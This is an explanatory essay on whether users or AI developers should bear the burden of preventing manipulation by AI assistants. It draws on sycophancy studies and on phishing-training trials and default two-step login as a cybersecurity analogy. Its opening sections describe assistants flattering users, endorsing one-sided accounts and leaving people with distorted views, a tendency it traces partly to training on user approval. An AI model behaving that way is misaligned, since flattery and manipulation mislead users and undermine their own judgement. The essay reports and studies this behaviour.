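# Should users or model developers be responsible for preventing manipulation by AI systems?

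## What it means to put the burden on users or on developers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language, and hundreds of millions of people ask them for advice on money, health, work and family. An assistant can mislead users by flattering them, playing on their fears, or presenting one side of a question as if it were the whole, and people sometimes act on what they read. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about how much of the work of preventing the resulting harm belongs to users and how much to the companies that make the assistants.

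In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman has quarrelled with her brother over the care of their father. Late one evening she describes the quarrel to an AI assistant, giving only her side, and asks whether she is right to have had enough. The assistant tells her that her feelings make complete sense and that setting a firm boundary would be an act of self-respect. She asks it to write a message to her brother, sends the cold, polished result, and by the weekend wishes she had phoned him instead.

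The woman could have prevented this by asking how the quarrel looked to her brother, or by waiting until morning. If she was using a family-advice app, its operator could have prevented it too. An operator is a business that builds its own product on a developer's model and can change some of the model's behaviour. This one may have instructed the model only to be supportive. The developer, the company that trained the model, could have trained it to agree less readily.

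In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more candid model. The flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends, than the other group.

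Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found similar regret among users who had sent messages the assistant drafted. These users later disowned the messages, in words like "it wasn't me". Several of the team work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk that the user would come away with a distorted picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though rates were much higher when people talked about relationships.

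### Manipulation, persuasion and psychological safety

From here on, manipulation means influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement. Honest persuasion offers reasons openly and leaves people free to reject them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction, in which rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. The assistant gives the woman a reason if it truthfully reminds her that her brother has missed every hospital appointment. It exploits her wish for approval if it tells her that any self-respecting person would cut him off.

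Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats it as hidden influence that targets weaknesses in how people decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though neither is hidden. It groups definitions by whether they focus on bypassing reason, trickery or pressure, and notes that some philosophers doubt any single definition can cover every case. The working definition above is broad for that reason.

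Intent is a harder problem, and it affects who should carry the burden. Nobody at the developer wanted the woman to fall out with her brother. But developers train models partly on human ratings, and people like flattery. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, and Sharma and colleagues found that the riskier conversations drew a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Training on approval can therefore produce a model that flatters users even though no one intended it to. Some philosophers would deny that such a system manipulates, since it has no intentions. Others, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the question, trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to avoid it. On that view, a developer can be at fault without planning to manipulate anyone.

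Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish between harm done by the process and harm in the outcome. If the woman's brother had not taken the message seriously, she would have suffered no bad outcome, but the assistant would still have bypassed her judgement. "Psychological safety" here covers both kinds of harm, since it means freedom from psychological harm and from manipulation by a product. (In management writing, the phrase means that members of a team can speak up without fear.) To make a similar idea measurable, Sharma and colleagues ask whether a conversation could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values.

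### Defaults and why people keep them

A default is the setting or behaviour a product has until someone changes it. A protection is opt-out if it is on by default, and opt-in if someone has to turn it on. A form that says "If you want to be an organ donor, please check here" is opt-in, and adding the single word "don't" before "want" makes it opt-out.

People tend to leave such boxes as they are. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts an experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to be organ donors when donation was the default and 42% when they had to opt in. Of those who had to choose with no default, 79% agreed, so many willing people did not become donors because of the opt-in form. It also cites a company where 86% of new employees joined the retirement plan when they were enrolled automatically and 50% when they had to sign up.

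Famous cases like those tend to show large effects. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely, and almost none of the variation appeared to come from sampling chance. Defaults clearly raised uptake in 46 of the 58 datasets, had no clear effect in ten and lowered uptake in two. They worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw the default as a recommendation or as what they already had.

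The search for those studies ended in May 2017, years before today's assistants, so the figure for AI products is a guess by analogy. Choosing an assistant's settings resembles a consumer choice, which suggests that defaults would have a strong effect. But the employee who never joined the retirement plan probably just hadn't got round to it, whereas users who enjoy being agreed with have a reason to switch off a protection against flattery, and they may be the ones it would have helped most.

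Developers already write defaults of this kind. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave, lists "choosing sensible defaults" as a general principle. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no customer can override, from defaults, which customers can, and it includes avoiding sycophancy among the defaults. Protection against flattery is therefore meant to apply unless someone opts out, though OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the document. Operators, whom OpenAI calls "developers", can also loosen the protection for users who never see the instruction.

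Protective defaults steer people through their inertia, so a sceptic might call them manipulative too. Susser and colleagues offer a usable test, under which such a nudge is manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a weakness instead of correcting for it. By that test, a default is mostly not manipulative if the developer publishes it and users can find and change it.

### The case for the developer's burden

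The best-known argument for placing the burden on developers comes from the law of accidents. According to a later reassessment of *The Costs of Accidents*, the economic question about accidents was how best to compensate victims until the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase changed it in the 1960s. Calabresi asked who could have prevented the accident most cheaply. A teaching video from the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, states the principle that the party able to prevent or remedy a harm at the lowest cost should pay to do so. Lawyers call that party the cheapest cost avoider. Jules Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, judged Calabresi's book the most important in its field in fifty years.

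The reasoning is about incentives more than blame. A party that bears the loss will spend on prevention as long as prevention costs less than the harm. If the law puts the loss on someone who can do little to prevent it, the accidents continue and the law changes only who pays for them.

For AI assistants, preventing manipulation looks like far more work for users collectively than for developers. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at a billion people a week. If each of them spent one extra minute a week checking its advice for flattery, that would take nearly 17 million hours a week, the working time of more than 400,000 full-time staff. The one-minute figure is arbitrary, but fixing the problem would have to take a developer a very large amount of work to come near that total, and a change to the model reaches every user at once.

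Developers also know more than users, because a company can see patterns across millions of conversations, while a user sees only one, in which flattery feels like good advice. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect persisted after controlling for personality and attitudes to AI, so it was not confined to naive users. Telling people they are talking to a chatbot may not help much either. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, points out that most people already know a chatbot is not human and respond to its social cues anyway. She wants developers to make chatbots less human-like by default.

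But the principle works cleanly only when care by one party makes care by the other unnecessary, and preventing some harms takes care by both. The woman can know that she left out her brother's side of the quarrel and the developer cannot, so she may well be the cheapest cost avoider for that part of the problem.

### The case for the user's own judgement

The opposing view starts from the idea that adults should judge for themselves. A developer that trains its model to resist flattery has to decide when agreement is flattery, and sometimes the woman is right that her brother behaved badly. A model that always sided with the absent person would be pushing her too. OpenAI makes a similar argument about its own power. It says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a vast number of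 people. Older American product law also respected choice. A Cato Institute article on product liability describes the traditional rule, under which someone hurt by an open and obvious danger bore the loss alone. That reasoning would apply to flattery only if flattery can be an open and obvious danger, which is disputed.

Users can also apply vigilance to any source, while a developer's protections cover only its own product. Someone who has learned to ask for the other side of a story can do so with a salesman, a politician, or a model that a stranger has altered and put online for download. *Better LLM Alignment by Empowering Humans to Safely Interact with LLMs* (Staddon and Oprea) argues from a security research perspective for helping users protect themselves. It proposes that people should be able to test what a model knows before relying on it and recognise signs of a bad answer. One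 possible sign comes from earlier work on security questions, in which GPT-4's answers were more often flawed when they did not start by addressing the question directly. These proposals are still research questions, and there is little evidence that ordinary users can apply them.

The best evidence on this side comes from an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments, and recorded which way each person was leaning. They then randomly assigned people to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than they did without a chat. Of 249 researchers asked to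 predict the result, 82% had expected the reverse. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker converging effect but did not drive people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people allow for the bias and keep the information. The convergence was stronger among those who used AI at least weekly.

This should make us less confident that the woman's evening is typical. It does not quite contradict the study by Cheng and colleagues, which compared a flattering model with a candid one and had no group that went without AI. A flattering assistant could leave people better off than no assistant but worse off than an honest one. The two studies also covered different topics, and people can probably allow for bias more easily in an investment tip than in a verdict on their own conduct. We also can't learn much from an average across 1,500 people about harms that occur in fewer than one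 conversation in a thousand.

### Why cybersecurity is the natural test

Both positions rest on a factual claim about which measures reduce harm, but there are only a few years of evidence on AI assistants. The same dispute is much older in computer security. Employers trained staff to spot fraudulent emails, while software companies switched protections on for everybody. The US government later pressed manufacturers to take on more of the burden from their customers. All this happened at scale, against persistent attackers, and organisations measured the results. The comparison is imperfect because a break-in violates a rule that a machine can check, while flattery doesn't.

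The measure that matters is the number of compromises, events in which an attacker gains access to an account or a machine. Much of the research on training instead counts clicks on simulated phishing emails, which are easier to measure. Phishing emails pose as a trusted sender to obtain a password or install a program. Employers send their staff harmless imitations and record how many people click on the link.

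Clicks on phishing links are only a proxy for compromised accounts. Someone who clicks, looks at the page and closes it has usually lost nothing, and someone who enters a password may still be safe if the login requires a second check. Click rates can also understate the risk. If training halves the click rate in a firm of a thousand people from 10% to 5%, fifty people would still click, and an attacker may need only one of them. Attackers also guess passwords or buy stolen ones, which click rates don't measure.

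Studies of AI manipulation have the same weakness. In nine experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A developer that cuts the number of flattering sentences has improved a measure similar to a click rate, but it would have to count messages like the one the woman sent to her brother to know whether it has protected anyone.

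## Training employees to recognise phishing emails

Employers train staff to recognise phishing in two main ways. The first is an annual awareness course, a set of videos and quizzes that every employee must complete and that covers phishing along with other hazards. The second is embedded training, in which employers send their own staff imitation phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the email was a test and points out the signs they missed, on the theory that people learn best right after a mistake.

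Both are user-side measures, which rely on users to protect themselves, and both are standard practice. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends annual training and monthly simulated attacks for all medium-sized and large healthcare organisations. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, describe a multibillion-dollar industry that sells embedded training as a service.

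Embedded training came out of university laboratories. In *Protecting People from Phishing* (2007), Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues compared two versions of it with ordinary security notices and found that the embedded lessons worked better. Innovations Report's *Carnegie Mellon researchers fight phishing attacks with phishing tactics* describes a related experiment, in which three groups of 14 volunteers role-played handling a mix of phishing, spam and genuine email. Those who got the lesson after falling for a phishing email tended to learn more and retain it better. It took much longer to find out whether the lessons would do the same for busy employees at work.

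### The UC San Diego Health trial

The largest controlled test of such training took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre in California. Ho and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated attacks on 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses, finance staff and administrators. In this randomised controlled trial, the hospital assigned staff by chance to five groups of about 3,950, so that researchers could attribute differences in outcome to the training. Members of the control group who clicked on a link saw only a "page not found" error. Those in the other four groups who clicked saw one of four lessons: a static page of general tips, an interactive exercise with questions, or a version of either tailored to the email they had just fallen for.

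Every employee got one email a month, and a click on its link counted as a failure. The security team let these emails past the spam filter, so the results cover attacks that reach an inbox. Across the whole staff, the least effective of the ten lures, a message about a suspended Outlook account, fooled 1.8% of recipients, and the most effective, about a change to the vacation policy, fooled 30.8%. The table gives the failure rates without training and the average rates across the four trained groups.

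| Lure | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login to an account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Docusign request | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

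With each lure weighted equally, the control group failed 13.76% of the time and the trained groups 12.04%. Training therefore prevented 1.7 failures per hundred emails, or about an eighth of all failures. In a statistical model that adjusts for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, training reduced the odds of failing by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14%. A difference like that is unlikely to be due to chance in so large a trial, so the lessons probably did help, but not much. An attacker who switched from the email about enrolling for benefits to the one about vacation policy would have more than tripled the number of victims, whether or not employees had been trained.

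The share of employees who had clicked on a link at least once rose from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and fell for the last. This is a problem for embedded training, which teaches only those who fail and so misses about nine in ten employees in a typical month, many of whom will fail later.

Everyone at the hospital had to take the annual course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues instead compared staff by how long ago they had taken it. Earlier research had found that what people learn from such courses fades within months, so staff who had just taken the course should have clicked less often than those who had taken it almost a year before. Instead, the odds of failing fell by 0.2% for each further month since the course, a difference small enough to be chance. This result doesn't rule out a lasting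 benefit shared by all staff, but it isn't evidence of one.

### Lessons that few people finished

Most employees barely looked at the embedded lessons. More than half of the visits to a lesson page ended within ten seconds. Readers closed the page at once in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the version, though browsers that block the timing script may account for some of these. Readers finished only 24% of the lessons. They finished repeat lessons about as often as their first one, so boredom with the exercise does not seem to explain the low completion rate.

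Interactive lessons look more promising. Among employees who got one, those who had finished a lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had not. But employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful people who would have clicked on fewer phishing links anyway. The difference would then be a selection effect, caused by who finished the lessons rather than by the lessons themselves.

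Ho and colleagues argue that carefulness cannot explain the whole difference, because people who finished the static pages did no better. But to finish a static page, readers only had to press a button at the bottom, while the interactive lesson required an answer to every question, so it may have picked out a more careful minority. Completion rates were 16% and 24% for the two interactive versions, against 33% and 24% for the static ones. Ho and colleagues leave the question open, and only a trial that randomly assigned people to complete the lesson could settle it. Even if the lesson caused the whole gain and everyone benefited equally, cutting a 12% failure rate by a fifth would leave almost one email in ten successful.

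### Trials at other organisations

An earlier trial, described in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), had a worse result. A partner company in logistics, finance, transport and IT sent eight simulated attacks to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. It showed half of them a lesson page whenever they failed, and showed the other half nothing. Employees in the lesson group clicked 3,593 times, 16% more than the 3,087 clicks in the other group. They also took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password.

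Employees did not have to read the lesson, and the researchers blame the harm on this way of delivering it rather than on training in general. Their follow-up questionnaire suggests a reason. Among respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have mistaken the page for security software that had just protected them. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is tentative.

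The same trial included a simpler measure that worked far better. For some participants, the email program showed a banner above the simulated attacks warning that the message looked suspicious. Participants with no banner clicked 3,964 times. An equally large group with a short banner clicked 1,427 times, and a group with a longer banner that listed the reasons for suspicion clicked 1,289 times. Both banners cut clicks by about two thirds, and the extra detail made no significant difference. Banners would probably work less well in practice. The company put them only on its own tests and never on odd-looking genuine mail, so employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. A real filter can also flag only the attacks it detects. Banners rely on software to identify suspicious messages but still leave the reader to decide what to do with them.

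*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial, designed to find out which part of embedded training helps. Besides its content, the lesson reminds people that phishing exists and hints that someone is counting their failures. The researchers randomly assigned 4,554 employees of a Swiss company to nine groups and sent each person three simulated attacks over six weeks. Some groups saw the lesson. Others got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. People in a control group were not told that they had failed.

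The comparison covers people who had failed once and could still fail again. In the control group, 7.9% entered their details on all three fake sites, against 0.7% of those who saw the lesson and 1.5% of those who got only the warning email. The warning group also clicked on fewer links than the lesson group. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder, since an email with hardly any teaching in it did at least as well as a lesson. The percentages are weak evidence because they represent about ten people in the control group, one in the lesson group and two in the warning group. The email also combined a reminder with a threat in front of the manager, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

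The team also tried several ways of improving the lesson. Employees who got it the following day did as well as those who got it immediately. Promising a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email had no visible effect. Forcing people who had failed twice to go through the material produced no significant improvement. In interviews, even employees who had failed repeatedly said they already knew most of the material.

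Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, repeated the exercise at an American financial technology firm, giving some staff a lecture and others a lecture plus exercises. According to the latest version of their paper, 12,511 people completed the study. Trained employees clicked on 10.5% of the simulated attacks and untrained employees on 9.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How hard the email was to spot mattered much more. The researchers rated each email in advance on a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and click rates rose from 7.0% for the easy ones to 15.0% for the hard ones.

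Although the total sample was large, the firm restricted the size of the control group, and only 462 untrained participants completed the study. With roughly one email per person, their click rate has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way, so a benefit the size of San Diego's 1.7 points could easily have gone undetected. The results also hint that training helped with the hardest lures, by about nine percentage points relative to its effect on easy ones. The paper treats this interaction as non-significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. With so few untrained people at each level of difficulty, the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It also contrasts with San Diego, where the largest proportional gain came on one of the easiest lures.

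### The case for compulsory training

Defenders of training can fairly object that employees in all these trials could mostly ignore the embedded lessons, which makes the trials a poor test of teaching. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme with compulsory lessons. Over 2024, a European holding company with 20 subsidiaries sent more than 13,000 simulated attacks to about 1,300 employees. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before resuming regular work. In January, before the compulsory lessons began, 8.5% of the emails succeeded. The paper reports that this rate fell by roughly half within six months and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter of the year.

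If training caused that fall, it did far more than in any of the controlled trials. But every employee was in the programme, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. The company also used 31 different email templates, with success rates ranging from 0% to 36% over the year, and no employee saw the same one twice. In the San Diego control group, which received no training, employees failed 31% of the time on the vacation email and 3.4% of the time on the login email. A company that sent the vacation email first and the login email six months later could have reported a ninefold improvement even if its training had no effect.

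Tóth and colleagues partly answer this by reporting that every type of emotional appeal became less effective at a similar rate over the year, which makes it less likely that one kind of lure produced the whole decline. Yet emails with the same appeal can differ greatly in how hard they are to recognise. The researchers classed both an offer of free company merchandise and an invitation to "CorporateGPT" as appeals to curiosity and greed, but 10.3% of recipients fell for the first and only 0.5% for the second. The time of year also affected the results, because a large share of the staff were away in July and August, and the failure rate reached its lowest point, 2.8%, in August.

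The paper also states that employees who failed and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again, but the researchers measured something different, which is that about 70% of those who failed once never failed again. Their own breakdown gives a figure nearer 65%, since 35.5% of staff failed at least once and 23% failed exactly once. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of those who clicked once never clicked again, though half of the participants had no lessons. Most people who fall for one simulated attack do not fall for a second within the year, whether or not they are trained.

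When new staff joined, they made up less than a tenth of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. This is some evidence for the programme, since one would expect it if training protected the others, but newcomers also don't yet know what an ordinary email from their employer looks like. Compulsory training is therefore supported by one encouraging study without a control group, while one small controlled comparison found no clear benefit. Whether it works is a more open question than whether voluntary training does.

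### Why click logs mislead

Most employers judge their training from the logs of their own phishing simulations, which are hard to interpret even with years of data. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 simulated campaigns at a large research university, covering 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Of the people who clicked on one email, 20.0% also clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who had not clicked. A manager might conclude from these figures that clicking is a habit, or that the lessons backfire.

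Another explanation is that some people are always more likely to click, perhaps because their job involves opening attachments from strangers or because they handle email in a hurry. They would click both times even if the first click and the lesson that followed it had no effect. Hydari and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. Using a simple model, they estimated the effect of one click on the chance of another at 11.6 percentage points. Adjusting for lasting differences between people reduced the estimate to 1.4 points. Their main model, which also accounts for each person's changing history of clicks and reports, gave an estimate of 7.1 points. They treat 1.4 and 7.1 as the likely limits of the effect.

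On this basis they conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, which may account for 85% to 90% of the apparent effect. That share follows from the lower limit. At the upper limit, the click and its lesson would account for around 60% of the apparent effect, so their conclusion is reasonable but not settled. Everyone who clicked also got a lesson, so the data cannot show the effect of a click without a lesson.

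The choice of method can even reverse the answer. A common way to deal with lasting differences between employees is to compare each one only with their own average. On the university's data, this method shows the click rate falling by 8.8 points after a click. The fall is an artefact of short records, though an employer could in good faith publish it as evidence that the lessons work. Someone who clicks on one email in ten has an average of 10%, and their result on the next email will nearly always be better than that average because their only click has already happened.

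The study also contains some practical hints for anyone who keeps using embedded lessons. A click on one email predicted a click on the next much more strongly when both used the same tricks, such as urgency or a promise of money. The added risk was 4.1 points when the emails shared no tricks and 11.1 points when they shared all of them. It almost vanished after lesson pages that appealed to readers' emotions or rules of thumb and also urged them to report suspicious mail, but grew slightly after pages that marked up the warning signs in the email. The study covered only 17 campaigns and did not assign pages at random, so these are ideas to test in a trial. The result for marked-up emails does at least fit the San Diego finding that lessons built around the reader's own email did no better than general ones.

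### From the laboratory to the inbox

The early laboratory studies may have been right about the easier question they tested. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies of cybersecurity training and found a large average effect, 1.02 standard deviations, on precursors of behaviour such as knowledge and attitudes. The estimate for behaviour itself was 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, which is compatible with no effect. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* adds that 48 of the studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions, while 33 measured behaviour, some of them only by asking people what they did. This mix of measures will make training look more effective in the literature than it is in practice.

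Laboratory volunteers also give training their full attention. Ho and colleagues mention one experiment in which people spent 15 minutes on the material, whereas the typical visit in San Diego lasted a few seconds. Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) complained in *Going Spear Phishing* that many early studies put students in unrealistic situations and had them imagine how they would respond to a message. A student playing an office worker in an experiment about email is already looking for something odd. When Caputo and colleagues ran a randomised trial with real employees, they found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff over three rounds of attacks.

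Several of the studies that Ho and colleagues review tested people soon after the lesson. Those that waited longer found that knowledge had declined after four or five months, and in one case after one month. Some early studies in real workplaces reported success but had no control group, so their results could reflect easier emails rather than learning.

Interviews that Lain and colleagues held at the end of their second trial suggest that people fall for phishing more because they are busy or distracted than because they don't know what it looks like. This helps explain the pattern, since participants in a laboratory are already paying attention when their knowledge is tested, whereas employees often know what to look for but are distracted. It also matters for the wider dispute about who should bear the burden of prevention. An employer can teach people once to recognise phishing, but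 they have to pay attention to every email, and none of these programmes gave them an easy way to do that. The same problem may arise with warnings about AI persuasion.

### Reporting attacks

Employees can still help by reporting phishing emails. Only one person has to notice an email and tell the security team, who can then delete it from everyone else's inbox, whereas keeping attackers out by vigilance alone requires every employee to resist every email.

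Lain and colleagues gave the first public test of this idea within a single large organisation. Their partner company gave about 21,000 employees a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. Around 10% of the reports of simulated attacks arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if attackers wrote to 100 people in a company of 1,000, the security team could expect between 8 and 25 reports, very probably one of them within five minutes. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months.

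Employees' reports were accurate enough to be useful. About 68% concerned phishing or other malicious email, or 79% if spam is counted as correct. An automatic system sorted the reports first, which left the IT staff with about one and a half decisions a day. In the last five months, employees also sent in 918 reports of real phishing, which the researchers matched to 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. This worked even though fewer than a third of the participants ever reported anything.

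It is less clear whether training makes employees report more. The San Diego trial did not measure reporting. Rozema and Davis found that trained employees reported 9.7% of the simulated attacks and untrained employees 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, clicking and then receiving a lesson raised the chance of reporting the next email by 0.8 percentage points, from a low base. Feedback may increase reporting more. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, employees who were told they had correctly spotted an attack went on to report more, although the researchers defined the groups partly by what people had already reported, which weakens the comparison. The most defensible use of a short lesson may be to tell employees that the reporting button exists and that somebody reads their reports.

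Reports of phishing emails can come too late to protect everyone. At the firm that Rozema and Davis studied, half of the individual reports took longer than 21 minutes. Of the 17 lures that drew both a report and a click, nine were reported first, typically by half an hour, and eight were clicked first. Training made no significant difference to that order. People who click before anyone reports the email need protection that works after the mistake, and Ho and colleagues suggest that employers with limited money would do better to spend it on such measures, for instance login protection that makes a stolen password less useful.

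## Two protections switched on by default: two-step login and macro blocking

An attacker who tricks someone into typing a password on a fake login page can often use it to enter the account. Two-step login, also called multifactor authentication, makes a stolen password much less useful by asking for a second kind of proof. This is usually something the user has, such as a phone that receives a code or shows a request to approve, or a small security key that plugs into the computer. It can also be a fingerprint. Large providers such as Google and Microsoft often ask for the second step only when a login looks unusual, such as one from a new device or another country.

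Few organisations used two-step login while it was opt-in. Microsoft reported in November 2023 that only 0.7% of its business customers' monthly users had it in 2017, despite promotional campaigns. The company stopped charging extra for it in 2018, but use rose to only 1.8% over the next year, so cost was evidently not the main obstacle. In *Introducing security defaults*, Weinert (2020) attributed the low use to most customers wanting the quickest route to working email and not touching the security settings until they get hacked.

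### Google's automatic enrolment

In October 2021, Mardini and Kim (2021) announced in *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* that Google would switch on two-step login for another 150 million accounts by the end of the year, and would also require two million YouTube creators to use it. Four months later, Kim (2022) reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had enrolled more than 150 million people and had seen "a 50% decrease in accounts being compromised among those users".

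Kim did not say what Google had compared, but the wording suggests the same accounts before and after enrolment. SC Magazine took the figure to mean that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as accounts Google had not enrolled. TechTarget's *Google: 2-step verification led to 50% fewer account hacks* kept close to the original wording, and its reporter asked Google for more information about the figure but got no reply.

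If Google compared the same accounts over time, the 50% includes the effect of everything else that changed in those months. A big phishing campaign might have ended, or Google might have improved its filters, and compromises would have fallen even without the second step. If Google compared enrolled with unenrolled accounts, the two groups may have differed from the start, because Mardini and Kim explained that Google was enrolling only accounts that already had suitable backup methods. People who have given Google a phone number and a second email address may look after their accounts better than people who haven't. If attackers broke into 10 in every 10,000 such accounts each year and 20 in every 10,000 of the rest, the enrolled group would have looked 50% safer even if enrolment had done nothing.

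Google could have measured the effect of two-step login by enrolling accounts in random order and comparing enrolled accounts with those still waiting. Neither announcement mentions such a comparison. The second step almost certainly helped, but the 50% figure is a company's summary of an unpublished analysis, so it deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

The number is also surprisingly small for a measure with such a strong reputation. TechTarget pointed out that most users could switch the protection off, that many complained about it in Google's help forum, and that a skilled con artist can still talk someone through the second step. Another likely reason is that Google already ran extra checks on suspicious logins before it enrolled anyone. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier Google research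 in which such checks stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Accounts with a phone number on file may therefore already have had much of the benefit.

### Microsoft's security defaults

Microsoft's equivalent for organisations is a package of settings called security defaults. It requires every user to register for two-step login, but users need the second step mainly on new devices and apps. Administrators need it more often because they can do more damage. The package also blocks older programs that cannot handle a second step. Microsoft introduced it for new customers in October 2019.

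Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, announced that Microsoft would extend default two-step login to older customers that had never changed a security setting. He expected this to protect another 60 million accounts. Administrators received a notice and then a prompt at login, where they could accept, postpone for up to 14 days or opt out. Their users then had 14 days to register. Gupta (2024), in *Update to security defaults*, announced the end of the 14-day grace period for users, so new users now have to register at their first login.

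By November 2023, more than 80% of new customers and more than 94% of existing ones had kept the settings. In the first months, only a few hundred of more than 60,000 organisations opted out, and Weinert wrote that most of them did so to set more detailed rules of their own. After years of persuasion, fewer than 2% of business users had two-step login. That share then passed 25%, helped by the move to remote work in the pandemic, and reached 37% by late 2023. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* puts it at 41% in 2024.

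The number of compromises this prevented is harder to estimate. In 2022 Weinert wrote that the 30 million organisations with security defaults experienced 80% less compromise than the overall customer population. But these organisations differed from the rest in ways that could affect the comparison. Many were new and small, with fewer accounts for an attacker to find and less old software. If Microsoft counted compromises per organisation, a firm of ten people would look safer than a firm of ten thousand simply because of its size. Other differences would have the opposite effect, since Weinert also described organisations without IT staff as often the most vulnerable. The overall population also included the protected organisations, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

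In 2023 Microsoft repeated the 80% figure, this time comparing against customers without security defaults. The two comparisons would normally produce different numbers, and Microsoft did not explain why they matched. Even a fair comparison would measure the effect of the whole package, not just the second login step. In Microsoft's data, blocking the older programs alone was associated with a 67% lower risk.

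Microsoft's consumer accounts provide a useful check because the company gave their users no choice. From 2013 it required a second factor for every Outlook, Skype and Xbox account, and locked out anyone who had not added one within 60 days. It reports that hacking fell by more than 80%. The fall cannot be due to careful users being more likely to opt in, since careless users had to comply too. As with Google, other changes over the same years could explain part of it. Each of these figures has a different flaw, and all come from the companies concerned, but they all indicate a large reduction. By comparison, phishing training at the San Diego hospital prevented about an eighth of failures, and those failures were clicks on test emails.

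### Why "99.9% of hacked accounts" can mislead

Microsoft's best-known statistic about two-step login is that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts did not have it. In 2020 Weinert made the stronger claim that two-step login could stop more than 99.9% of compromises. This does not follow from the statistic, because hardly any accounts had two-step login at the time. If 1% of accounts had a protection that did nothing, about 99% of hacked accounts would still lack it.

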